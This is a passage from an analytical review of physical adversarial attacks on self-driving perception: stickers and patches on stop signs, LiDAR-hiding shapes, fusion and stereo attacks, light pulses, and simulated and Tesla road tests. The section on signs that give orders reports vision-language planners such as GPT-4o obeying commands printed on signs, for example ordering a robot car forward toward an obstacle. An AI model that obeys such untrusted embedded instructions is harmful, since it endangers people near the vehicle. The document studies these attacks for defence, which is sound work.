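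Close cropping also removes most of the effect of distance and slant, because every sign fills the frame. That frame was 32 by 32 pixels in the stop-sign work, whereas each YOLO prediction used at least 64 by 64. A detector can also use the surroundings, such as the post and the roadside. The stop-sign team later tested less precise crops, and the classifiers still rarely got the sign right. That result addresses part of this objection, but not the part about surroundings.

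Lu and colleagues also argued, on more theoretical grounds, that a network with high test accuracy can't have many adversarial images among the pictures it normally receives. A sticker that works from every distance and angle needs a continuous family of such images, one for each view, and they found it puzzling that a network would misclassify them all. They thought it more likely that cropping had removed the differences between views. The 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier took for a rifle from nearly every side, counts against their argument, because an attacker can search for a pattern that causes mistakes across many views instead of relying on chance.

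They did not claim that detectors were immune, only that no evidence of a successful physical attack existed yet.

### Stop signs that YOLO missed

The evidence came in 2018, when Eykholt and colleagues adapted RP2 to detectors. Instead of pushing one label towards another, the new version minimises the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the picture:

$$J_d(x) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$$

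Here $s$ runs over the cells of YOLO's grid and $b$ over the boxes in each cell. Suppose three boxes give the stop sign probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The search lowers the first probability until it falls below 0.6, then starts lowering the second, and continues until every box's probability is below the detection threshold (0.25 by default).

Early versions failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as the Illinois group would have predicted. The team therefore placed and rotated the sign at random at every step of the search. They also replaced the norm penalty with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

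$$TV(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} |\delta_{i+1,j} - \delta_{i,j}| + |\delta_{i,j+1} - \delta_{i,j}|$$

A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, although both rows are the same size under any ordinary norm. A total variation penalty therefore favours broad patches of colour, which a camera can resolve from farther away.

For the test, the team filmed the sign from 30 feet until it left the picture. The figures give the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, and those for Faster R-CNN show how well the attack transferred:

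| Attack | Place | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Poster | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers | Indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers | Outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Physical adversarial examples for detectors exist. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026), describes a separate attack called ShapeShifter, which used EOT to make Faster R-CNN detect stop signs as other objects. The Illinois group was right about the 2017 stickers, and the "(currently)" in their title was appropriate.

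The rates deserve some caution. The tables have no row for a clean sign, so they don't show how many frames the detectors would have missed anyway. Faster R-CNN also used a threshold of 80%, so a sign it gave a 75% probability counted as missed. Outdoors, it still found the stickered sign in about four frames out of five, and Eykholt and colleagues expect a real system to go by the majority of its predictions. The videos also start at 30 feet, too close for a car at 30 mph to stop in time.

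The same team tried an appearing attack, in which stickers make YOLO detect stop signs that aren't there. The search for a sticker pattern first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, then the probability that the object is a stop sign. The team put several copies on an office wall and a cupboard and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the attack was sensitive to the stickers' size, the surroundings and camera movement. An attacker could use such stickers to make cars stop where they shouldn't.

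### Shapes that hide from LiDAR

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that fires laser pulses and uses the reflections to build a 3D cloud of points. Stickers barely affect it because they only change an object's colour. An attacker has to change the object's shape, so the search moves the corners of a 3D model instead of altering pixels as RP2 does.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports a test in which a car carrying a LiDAR drove past a 3D-printed adversarial object. The LiDAR module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, missed the object in all 36 frames. It detected a plain box in 12 of 18 frames, so it also missed an ordinary object a third of the time. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey, reports a 71% success rate for a white-box hiding attack with objects of this kind and low success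 for the black-box version.

An object that hides only itself is of limited use, and Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, looked for a shape that hides the car underneath it when strapped to the roof. For every box $y$ that overlaps the real car's box $y^*$ and has a confidence $s$ above 0.1, they add a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{(y,\,s)} -\text{IoU}(y^*, y)\, \log(1 - s)$$

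A box at 90% confidence contributes up to 2.30 to the objective and one at 10% only up to 0.11, so the search concentrates on confident, well-placed boxes. Another term keeps the surface smooth. For detectors whose gradients can't be computed, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of several shapes and mixes and mutates the rest.

The attack succeeded 77.3% of the time against the PIXOR detector, 57.5% against PointPillar and 32.3% against PointRCNN. Tu and colleagues suspect that PointRCNN resists because it proposes a box for every laser point, and a nearby car returns many points. The attack on PointRCNN almost never worked close to the sensor. The shape made for PointPillar hid 54.9% of cars when transferred to PIXOR, but the shape made for PIXOR hid only 8.2% from PointPillar.

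"Hidden" overstates some of these cases, because the rates count a car as hidden unless a predicted box matches it with an IoU above 0.7. A box of the right size placed 80 centimetres too far forward on a 4.5-metre car fails that test, though a driving system would probably still brake for the car. Tu and colleagues also plotted results for looser thresholds, at which detection still dropped considerably. They tested the attack by adding simulated laser points to recorded scans and did not print any physical objects.

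In their most practical result, an unaltered model of a couch on a car's roof hid the car from the detector PIXOR 23.3% of the time, and a canoe did so 26.9% of the time. Moving the couch's surface by no more than 3 centimetres raised the couch's rate to 68.6%. People do carry couches and canoes on their cars, so the search for attacks also exposed a weakness that can cause failures without an attacker.

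### One object for two sensors

A common reply to all these attacks is that a car with several sensors can rely on whichever one the attacker hasn't fooled. This assumes that nobody can fool all of them at once, and some mathematical guarantees similarly assume that only a few sensors are corrupted. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). Changing an object's shape alters both its LiDAR points and its appearance to a camera, so they started from everyday objects, such as a traffic cone, and computed a single shape to fool both sensors, which in the cone's case looks like an ordinary cone with some wear.

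The researchers attacked the fusion software in Apollo and in Autoware, another open-source driving system. They tested three types of object, each in 100 recorded road scenes, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Shapes computed for one fusion algorithm worked on another about 75% of the time. A real car's LiDAR system failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up that tested camera and LiDAR together, the physical object went undetected by both sensors from 85–90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

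These results show that fusing camera and LiDAR isn't a sufficient defence alone. However, they assume a white-box attacker, and the shape was not designed to fool radar, which many cars use for emergency braking. Cao and colleagues reply that emergency braking is imperfect, citing a study in which the systems of popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time, but such systems might still prevent the other 40%.

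In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found only six that interfere with sensor fusion. One of them, by Zhu and colleagues, describes objects that disturb camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time, so even adding a third sensor doesn't guarantee protection. In another, the frustum attack, the attacker feeds the LiDAR false points that are consistent with the camera image. This can work because a single camera is bad at judging distance, so its image provides little evidence against a LiDAR reading that puts a real car in the wrong place. Khan and colleagues also criticise 16 of the 48 studies for recommending fusion as a defence against the attack they describe without testing it.

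### Stripes in front of two cameras

Some robots and cars measure distance with a stereo camera, which compares the views from two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. The software looks for the shift $d$ (the disparity) at which a point $x$ in the left picture best matches the right picture, meaning the shift with the lowest matching cost $C(x, d)$. A pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels makes this ambiguous:

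$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + np), \qquad n = \dots, -1, 0, 1, \dots$$

Suppose that for some camera the distance in metres is 700 divided by the shift in pixels. An object 7 metres away shifts by 100 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, shifts of 80 and 120 pixels match just as well, which would put it 8.75 or 5.83 metres away.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida announcement from September 2026, reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi, with two universities in Japan, found this weakness in all of the several sensors, traditional algorithms and AI models it tested. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of it closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. Rampazzi stresses that fences and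 other regular structures can cause the same error by accident. The announcement gives no error rates, so it does not establish how often such structures would make a car brake.

In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that plain repetition fools stereo models when it covers the whole picture but hardly at all on a small printed patch. For a repeated pattern 7 metres away, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres. Adding regular gaps between the repeated textures made the patch far more effective, and it then also fooled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. The Florida team reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The two findings are compatible if placement and design matter more than repetition, but comparing them would require the pattern sizes and distances from both studies.

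An attacker can also cover the whole object. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that makes an object appear to be at the same depth as the background behind it. The researchers tested the texture in simulation and on real stereo pictures, and it led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full perception system.

### Attacks with light

Printed perturbations are visible, which limits where an attacker can leave them. Gupta and Passerone describe two attacks that use light to avoid some of this problem. Retroreflective patches change how a sign looks only when a car's headlights hit them at night. GhostStripe uses flickering LEDs to put stripes in the camera's picture that people at the scene can't see. This works because many cameras read out an image row by row, so a fast flicker lights some rows and not others.

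*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an earlier stage, before any neural network receives the picture. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. This technique, temporal high dynamic range (HDR), assumes that the light stays the same between exposures. Pulses from a bright lamp break this assumption by adding more light to some exposures than to others. The merged picture can then come out darker than it would have without the lamp, whereas a steady beam makes it brighter.

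Tests on eight camera platforms produced different failures on different cameras. The picture went extremely dark in 50.0% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera also reported low visibility in all 10 trials with the pulsed light and in none with steady light or irregular flashing, which rules out plain dazzling as the explanation.

Domeke and colleagues ran the driving test on a stationary comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The area around a traffic cone went severely dark in 23.0% of frames, and the display no longer showed the planned path or the warning that the path was blocked. They don't say which part of the software was responsible, and because nothing was moving, they couldn't observe what the car would have done. The attack needs a clear line of sight and works best at short range, in dim surroundings,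 with the lamp aimed almost straight at the camera. It does not cover cameras that capture bright and dark areas simultaneously.

This attack did not involve searching for a perturbation, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network. Training a detector on adversarial stickers, however many, would not help it detect a cone that is missing from the image.

### Signs that give orders

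A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Some robots use one as a planner. The model receives a camera image and a question, such as what the vehicle should do next, and a conventional controller carries out the answer. Because the model can read text in the image, an attacker can give it instructions by writing them on a sign.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model would obey short commands written on signs. The team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, used another language model to propose wordings and revise them according to which ones the target obeyed. A search program then chose the wording and colours together, so that one sign would work across many pictures. The attacker needs no access to the target's parameters but knows its task and standing instructions.

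They tried three tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, a driving model called DriveLM had to choose a manoeuvre, and a drone system called CloudTrack had to find a police car. Each ran on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, a smaller open model. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal, on pictures that the search had not used:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
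|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

On the pictures that the search did use, the GPT-4o rates were 72.8%, 81.8% and 92.0%. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for tracking, 95.5%, which doesn't match its tables, and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives a lower one for landing, 68.1%. In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

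Most of these tests used still pictures. In a flight simulator, the drone's decisions also affected its path. It landed on the clear roof every time until the team put a "Safe to land" sign on the roof with debris, and then it chose that roof in 92% of runs.

Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs with a small robot car, which should have stopped because another robot was parked in front of it. GPT-4o ordered the car to proceed in 87.8% of cases with a sign on the parked robot, 92.5% with a sign off to one side and 4.3% with no sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. These figures are based on the commands that the models gave for photographs from the car's camera, so they are not collision rates. A sign with irrelevant text would have been a better control than no sign, because it would have shown how much of the effect comes from the command on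 the sign.

### Meaning and pixels

A sticker on a stop sign works by making the network misclassify the sign. In the robot-car trial, by contrast, GPT-4o read the sign correctly, recognised the robot ahead and noted that the car might collide with it. It still ordered the car forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Its mistake was to obey a sign that it had no reason to trust. Reading signs more accurately does not prevent this mistake and may make it more likely. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher attack success rates on new pictures to its better text recognition.

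Printing, distance and blur destroy delicate pixel patterns, but people design letters to stay legible despite them. Commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English ("Turn izquierda") also worked on the driving model, so an attack can work even if some passers-by don't understand the sign.

Appearance still mattered, so the distinction isn't absolute. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 72.8%. Good colours with badly chosen words fooled it 6.3% of the time. A person would read the same message in black and white as in colour, so part of the effect depends on something like an ordinary perturbation.

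Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional adversarial patch in the landing task. They used full access to a third model, LLaVA-v1.6, to compute a patch covering 5.5% of the picture, which succeeded 10% of the time. A patch covering 64% of the picture succeeded 40% of the time but would be too large to go unnoticed. They suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning interferes with a patch computed only to force the final answer. The signs and the patches targeted different models, so the comparison between them is rough, and a better patch attack might succeed more often.

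For premise 4, this means that research on stickers may reveal little about signs that contain instructions. Training on adversarial patches can teach a model to recognize a stop sign correctly, but not whose instructions to follow. A car can't ignore all text either, since a road worker may hold up a sign that it should obey. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task, which is much harder to specify than the correct label for a picture.

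### What remains open about machines in use

Burbano and colleagues' robots all produce a command in words before they move. Vision-language-action models skip that step and turn pictures and instructions directly into movements, so the CHAI rates can't be applied to them. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how newer models respond to a sign put up by a stranger.

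For cars, the main uncertainty is how the rest of the system responds to a bad reading. If a stereo camera underestimates the distance to an obstacle, one car may stop and another may not, depending on whether the software gives the camera more weight than the radar. Manufacturers rarely publish such rules. Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies they reviewed used recorded data or simulators, and that attacks on LiDAR and radar mostly assumed full knowledge of the target. They attribute this to cost, safety rules and access to equipment, and recommend controlled tests on closed tracks or with real vehicle hardware connected to a simulator.

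## Simulated driving: does a misread sign change what the car does?

A car may still stop even if its detector misses the stop sign in most frames. To find out, researchers have to connect the detector to the rest of a driving system and see how the car responds to the altered sign. Because testing with a real car is expensive and can be dangerous, most researchers use a simulator, a program that draws the street, calculates how the virtual car moves and records whether it crosses the stop line.

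### From the camera to the brakes

Driving software usually works in four stages. Detection draws labelled boxes on each camera frame. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one record per object, called a track, so that the software doesn't lose a sign because of one blurred frame. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns them into steering, throttle and braking.

A typical tracker creates a track once the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes the track after $R$ consecutive misses. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets $H$ to 4 and $R$ to 40 at 20 frames per second. The simulated car therefore keeps tracking a stop sign for two seconds after last detecting it, and at 30 mph it covers 27 metres in that time.

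The planner starts to brake when the distance to a tracked sign falls to the braking distance:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed and $a$ is the deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), hard braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in 15 metres, and gentle braking at 3.4 m/s² stops it in 26. If the tracker deletes the sign while the car is slowing down, the planner makes the car speed up again.

So to make the car run the sign, an attacker has to either prevent the tracker from creating a track or hide the sign for $R$ frames in a row so that the tracker deletes the track. Making the detector miss the sign in a few scattered frames is not enough.

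The simulations also run in a closed loop, meaning each action changes what the camera sees next. For example, a car that brakes approaches the sign more slowly, so it gets more frames and more chances to detect the sign.

### Hidden signs and ordinary stops

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks in this way: the detector version of RP2, SIB ("Seeing Isn't Believing") and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes"). They printed full-size stop signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They split this distance into nine ranges and measured each detector's detection rate in each range, using at least 400 frames per rate.

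They then used these rates in SVL, a driving simulator. SVL reported the virtual sign's position, and the team's program randomly discarded these reports at the rate the real detector had missed the printed sign at the same distance. The remaining reports went to a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller of the type used in OpenPilot. The car made ten runs for each attack at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs.

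None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign. RP2 had hidden the sign from YOLO v2 in 71.2% of cases, and the other attacks had success rates between 5.2% and 53.3%, depending on the detector. The share of frames in which the detector found the sign explains most of this:

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v3, clean | YOLO v3, SIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% |
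| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues give the example of SIB at 30 mph, where the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the attacked sign 90.4% of the time, so the tracker was already tracking the sign when the car had to start braking. At 20 frames per second, the car spends about seven frames in that range, and the detector finds the sign in six or seven of them. Even if the tracker drops the sign after only six misses, the chance that the detector misses it in six given frames in a row is $0.096^6$, less than one in a million.

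The 71.2% for RP2 is also misleading because it is an average miss rate over all nine ranges, and YOLO v2 could not detect even a clean sign from beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate for the clean sign over the same ranges is 66.4%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. The attack lowered the detection rate only within 10 metres of the sign, where a car at these speeds can no longer stop in time.

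Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26% in any one setting. The simulation may also have made violations less likely than they would be in real driving, because it discarded reports independently of each other, whereas real misses tend to cluster since successive frames look alike. Suppose a detector misses five frames out of ten. A tracker that deletes a sign after five consecutive misses would keep it if the misses alternated with detections, but delete it if all five came together.

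### The same result on another platform

Several of the same researchers had found a similar result a year earlier. Shen and colleagues built PASS, an open platform for testing attacks on complete driving systems, and used it to test RP2, SIB and ShapeShifter. They ran 45 scenarios, combining five speeds from 10 to 30 mph with three lighting conditions and three weather conditions. RP2 and SIB never caused a violation. ShapeShifter made the car run the sign in every trial at 10 mph and in none at higher speeds.

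At 15 mph and above, ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 99% of frames within 10 metres, but the car still stopped every time because the tracker keeps a detected sign for two seconds. At 10 mph the car covers about 9 metres in that time, so an attack that works over the last 10 metres can continue after the tracker has dropped the sign. At 15 mph it covers 13 metres, and it has already begun to brake for a sign that the detector no longer finds.

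One version of the driving system also had a map with the stop sign on it, and with the map the car stopped even at 10 mph. Evtimov and colleagues had warned that maps go out of date, but an accurate one helped here.

Shen and colleagues also cite an estimate that hiding an object from the detector 98% of the time may not be enough to affect the tracker. Engineers add trackers to cope with blurred frames and brief obstructions, so any protection against attackers is accidental, and an attacker who knows about the tracker can plan for it.

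### How SysAdv corrects the attacks

Wang and colleagues did this with SysAdv, a method for redesigning existing attacks. RP2 and FTE search for a pattern that works on average across many sign sizes in the image. SysAdv changes which sizes are included in that average and how much weight each one gets.

The older attacks gave every size in their range the same weight, although a driving car does not see all sizes equally often. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. While the sign is far away, it grows slowly and stays near the same size for many frames. Close up, it grows quickly. For a car at constant speed, the number of frames at size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$, so SysAdv draws each size with probability

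$$p(s_i) = \frac{1/s_i^2}{\sum_{k} 1/s_k^2}$$

If the only sizes were 50 and 100 pixels, the search would use the smaller one 80% of the time.

The other flaw was the range of sign sizes sampled. Once the car is closer than its minimum braking distance, hiding the sign makes no difference because the car can't stop in time. Beyond the distance at which the detector first finds a clean sign, the detector would miss the sign anyway. SysAdv samples only sizes that correspond to distances between these limits, which Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range. In a purely simulated test of RP2, sampling sizes from 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign 68.3% of the time at 10–15 metres. Sampling from 30 to 416 pixels never hid it at that distance, though it worked much better at 4–5 metres.

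The team printed the new signs, filmed them and repeated the simulation:

| Attack | Detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
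| FTE | YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Correcting only the weights raised it by 20 points and correcting only the range by 28, so the full increase required both changes. The single violation with YOLO v5 at 25 mph also required a total variation penalty, which favours broad patches of colour. The table leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes ran a clean sign.

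The attacks worked better on faster cars. At 35 mph the car has to start braking about 20 metres from the sign, so the attack only has to work beyond that distance, where the sign looks small and is easy to hide. At 25 mph it has to work down to about 10 metres. The overall success rate, which is the usual score, is a poor measure of whether an attack works at the distances that matter. SysAdv raised RP2's overall rate from 71.2% to 87.8%, but raised its rate within the critical range from 33.1% to 84.6%.

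To do this, the attacker needs a fair idea of the car's braking distance and full access to the detector, but not the tracker's exact settings, because Wang and colleagues assumed a tracker that keeps objects for a long time after the detector loses them. When they tried other settings at 35 mph, they found that the original FTE attack could also make the car run the sign. With gentle braking, this happened in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, which drop an object after six missed frames, and in 50% with Autoware's, which drop it after five. With hard braking, both rates fell to zero. SysAdv made the car run the sign in about 98% of runs across all the settings they tried.

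The simulated car failed more often with pedestrians than with stop signs. The team simulated a person wearing an adversarial T-shirt, which has a published pattern that hides people from detectors. The original pattern led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and the SysAdv version in about 82%. Their claim that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole system therefore holds only for stop signs. However, they give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these crashes might have happened anyway, especially at 35 mph.

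### A test by another team

PASS and SysAdv come from overlapping groups, so a separate test is useful. To test a defence, Wu, Guo and colleagues (*AdROD*, 2026) put a SysAdv patch on a stop sign in CARLA, another driving simulator. Without the defence, the car stopped safely for a clean sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, but with the patch on the sign, its performance worsened rapidly as its speed rose.

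This confirms that a redesigned attack can change what a simulated car does, and that the effect is worse at higher speeds. It doesn't contradict the finding that the older attacks failed, since the team did not test those in the simulator. The simulated car also followed a simpler rule than a full tracker. It began to stop once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive.

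However, in the same study, a printed SysAdv patch filmed from a car had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. At 40 km/h and 20 frames per second, the camera records about 14 frames over that stretch, far more than the stopping rule requires. A car with that camera and rule would probably have stopped for the printed sign, even though the patch hid it in every frame between 8 and 4 metres.

### Patches that stop or steer a car

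In some driving systems, a neural network takes camera images and outputs either driving commands or waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, with no separate sign detector or tracker. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three such systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, which were all open-source entries to the CARLA Leaderboard, a yearly competition for driving agents. The attacker knew the neural network's parameters but nothing about the rest of the agent's code.

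On a straight road, the team placed patches on the surface that made the car stop with all three agents. The method therefore worked across agents, but this is a weaker result than a transfer attack, because the team computed a separate patch for each agent with full access to its network. With TCP, the team also tried no patch, a patch of random noise and a patch computed without allowing for light and colour in the simulator. The car drove on in all these cases, but the full version stopped it in each of three trials.

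Steering was much harder to manipulate. The team tried to push TCP and NEAT into the opposite lane on the straight road and to make them miss a right turn. At first every patch failed, although the patches changed the networks' predictions. On the straight road, for example, TCP's network predicted a left turn, but the car received no command to turn left.

Two parts of the agents were responsible. One is a rule in both agents that steers the car towards the next target on the GPS route if the predicted waypoints lead in too different a direction. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the patches made the car leave its lane. They also analysed the routes in one simulated town and found that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations.

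Switching the rule off in NEAT made no difference. The team thinks this was due to its PID controller, which computes each steering command from the error $e$, the gap between the desired and the current direction:

$$u(t) = K_P\, e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_D \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, and the constants $K$ set their weights. The controller offers limited protection. NEAT left its lane when the team bypassed the network and fed in a constant left turn with the rule off, so the controller probably resisted the patch because the false signal was too weak or too brief.

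The GPS rule can't distinguish an attack from any other error, and it protects the car only where the route conflicts with what the attacker wants the car to do. It doesn't prevent a false stop, because GPS directions don't show whether there is a reason to brake. Nor would it help against an obstacle that the car fails to detect, such as the altered traffic cone made by Cao and colleagues.

### Stop signs that aren't there

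An appearing attack is easier than a hiding attack because the tracker only has to accept the false sign once, though this must happen early enough. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, which uses an image generator to produce pictures that a detector misclassifies as a road sign. In a user study, only 21% of people saw a real sign in them. In tests on PASS, the car stopped for the false sign in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with three versions of earlier attacks.

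They attribute the difference mainly to range. In an outdoor comparison, YOLO v3 recognised DiffSign from as far as 30 metres but SIB's false sign only from about 15, even though SIB's makers had used YOLO v3 to compute their sign and the DiffSign team had not. SIB's sign had fooled the same detector 98.6% of the time in a separate digital test, but that score does not measure whether the detector recognises the false sign from far enough away for the car to brake.

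Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to keep a false sign in view for longer. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. The car never stopped when a single pedestrian wore the picture, or when two stood still wearing half of it each. When the two walked along the pavement at roughly the car's speed, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

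The controls make this result hard to interpret. The car stopped in 3 of 10 runs with the plain flower and in 1 of 10 with ordinary clothes. Even the difference between 5 of 10 and 1 of 10 could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14). On the detector that the researchers used to compute the pattern, the adversarial flower had succeeded 32.57% of the time and the plain flower only 0.66%. Most of that advantage disappeared when a different model drove the car. The runs suggest that movement matters, since the car never stopped for pedestrians who stood still, whatever they wore.

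### What a simulator can and cannot show

Unlike a road test, a simulation lets researchers repeat the same approach with only one thing changed. Wong and colleagues did this when they switched off a single rule and saw the car leave its lane. Comparing the runs shows what caused the failure, which a collision rate alone would not.

Whether the same thing would happen on a road depends partly on how realistic the simulator's images are. Shen and colleagues compared the detector's confidence in a ShapeShifter sign on 20 real drives with its confidence in the simulator. The average correlation was 0.75, which they consider sufficient. But this covers one attack at 10 mph, and some of the agreement may come from the sign growing larger in both cases. Wu and colleagues had to choose how closely the patch's brightness should match the scene, and a closer match would have weakened the attack. Wong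 and colleagues turned off realistic lighting on their patches because it bleached the colours in daylight. Both this and the patches' size, at least two metres across, favoured the attacker.

Another problem is that simulated drivers often respond wrongly to unaltered signs. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues checked 27 agents from the CARLA Leaderboard and found only one that stopped properly at stop signs and drove on when there was none. They suspect the competition penalises running a stop sign too lightly. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a set of 5,800 simulated scenes covering 34 traffic signs, also shows that current planners can score well on standard measures while obeying signs poorly. A test of a hiding attack on such an agent is hard to interpret without runs past a clean sign, because the agent might have failed to stop anyway.

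For premise 3, the simulations show that a physical attack can cause a violation or a collision in a complete driving system if the attacker designs it with that system in mind. They don't show how often this would happen to cars in use. The strongest results assume full access to the detector, and the driving software was assembled for research or entered in a competition. Production cars may also use different rules for remembering signs. Wang and colleagues say that the effect on real driving systems remains unclear, and call for measurements on commercial ones such as Tesla's.

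## Tests on cars sold to the public

Carmakers keep their software closed, so testers can rarely compute an attack on the neural network inside a production car. Instead, they usually alter a sign or a road, drive the car there and watch what it does or what its dashboard shows. Two security companies did this with Teslas in 2019 and 2020, and a university team later compared four models from different makers.

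### Stickers on a road and tape on a sign

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The lab first tried to make the car miss a lane line. Patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but only when they were so conspicuous that the team expected drivers to notice them. The researchers suspect that the lane-recognition network was hard to fool because Tesla had trained it on many broken and covered lines.

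Creating a false lane was easier. The team put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. While steering itself, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The team doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the test doesn't establish how reliably this happens.

The car also used a neural network to decide from a camera picture whether it was raining. The team raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82 by altering image files in ways people could hardly see. In a physical test, they put a television in front of the windscreen and used the car's responses to find a pattern that started the wipers. They could read the rain score because they had broken into their own car's computer. An attacker would not have to do this to the victim's car, but would probably want a similar car to practise on.

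Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies alongside the results. Tesla objected that drivers don't encounter televisions in front of their windscreens, and called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the lab's work, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019). In its reply about the lane test, Tesla didn't dispute that the software made a dangerous mistake. It relied on the driver to correct the mistake, which would not work in a car that nobody supervises.

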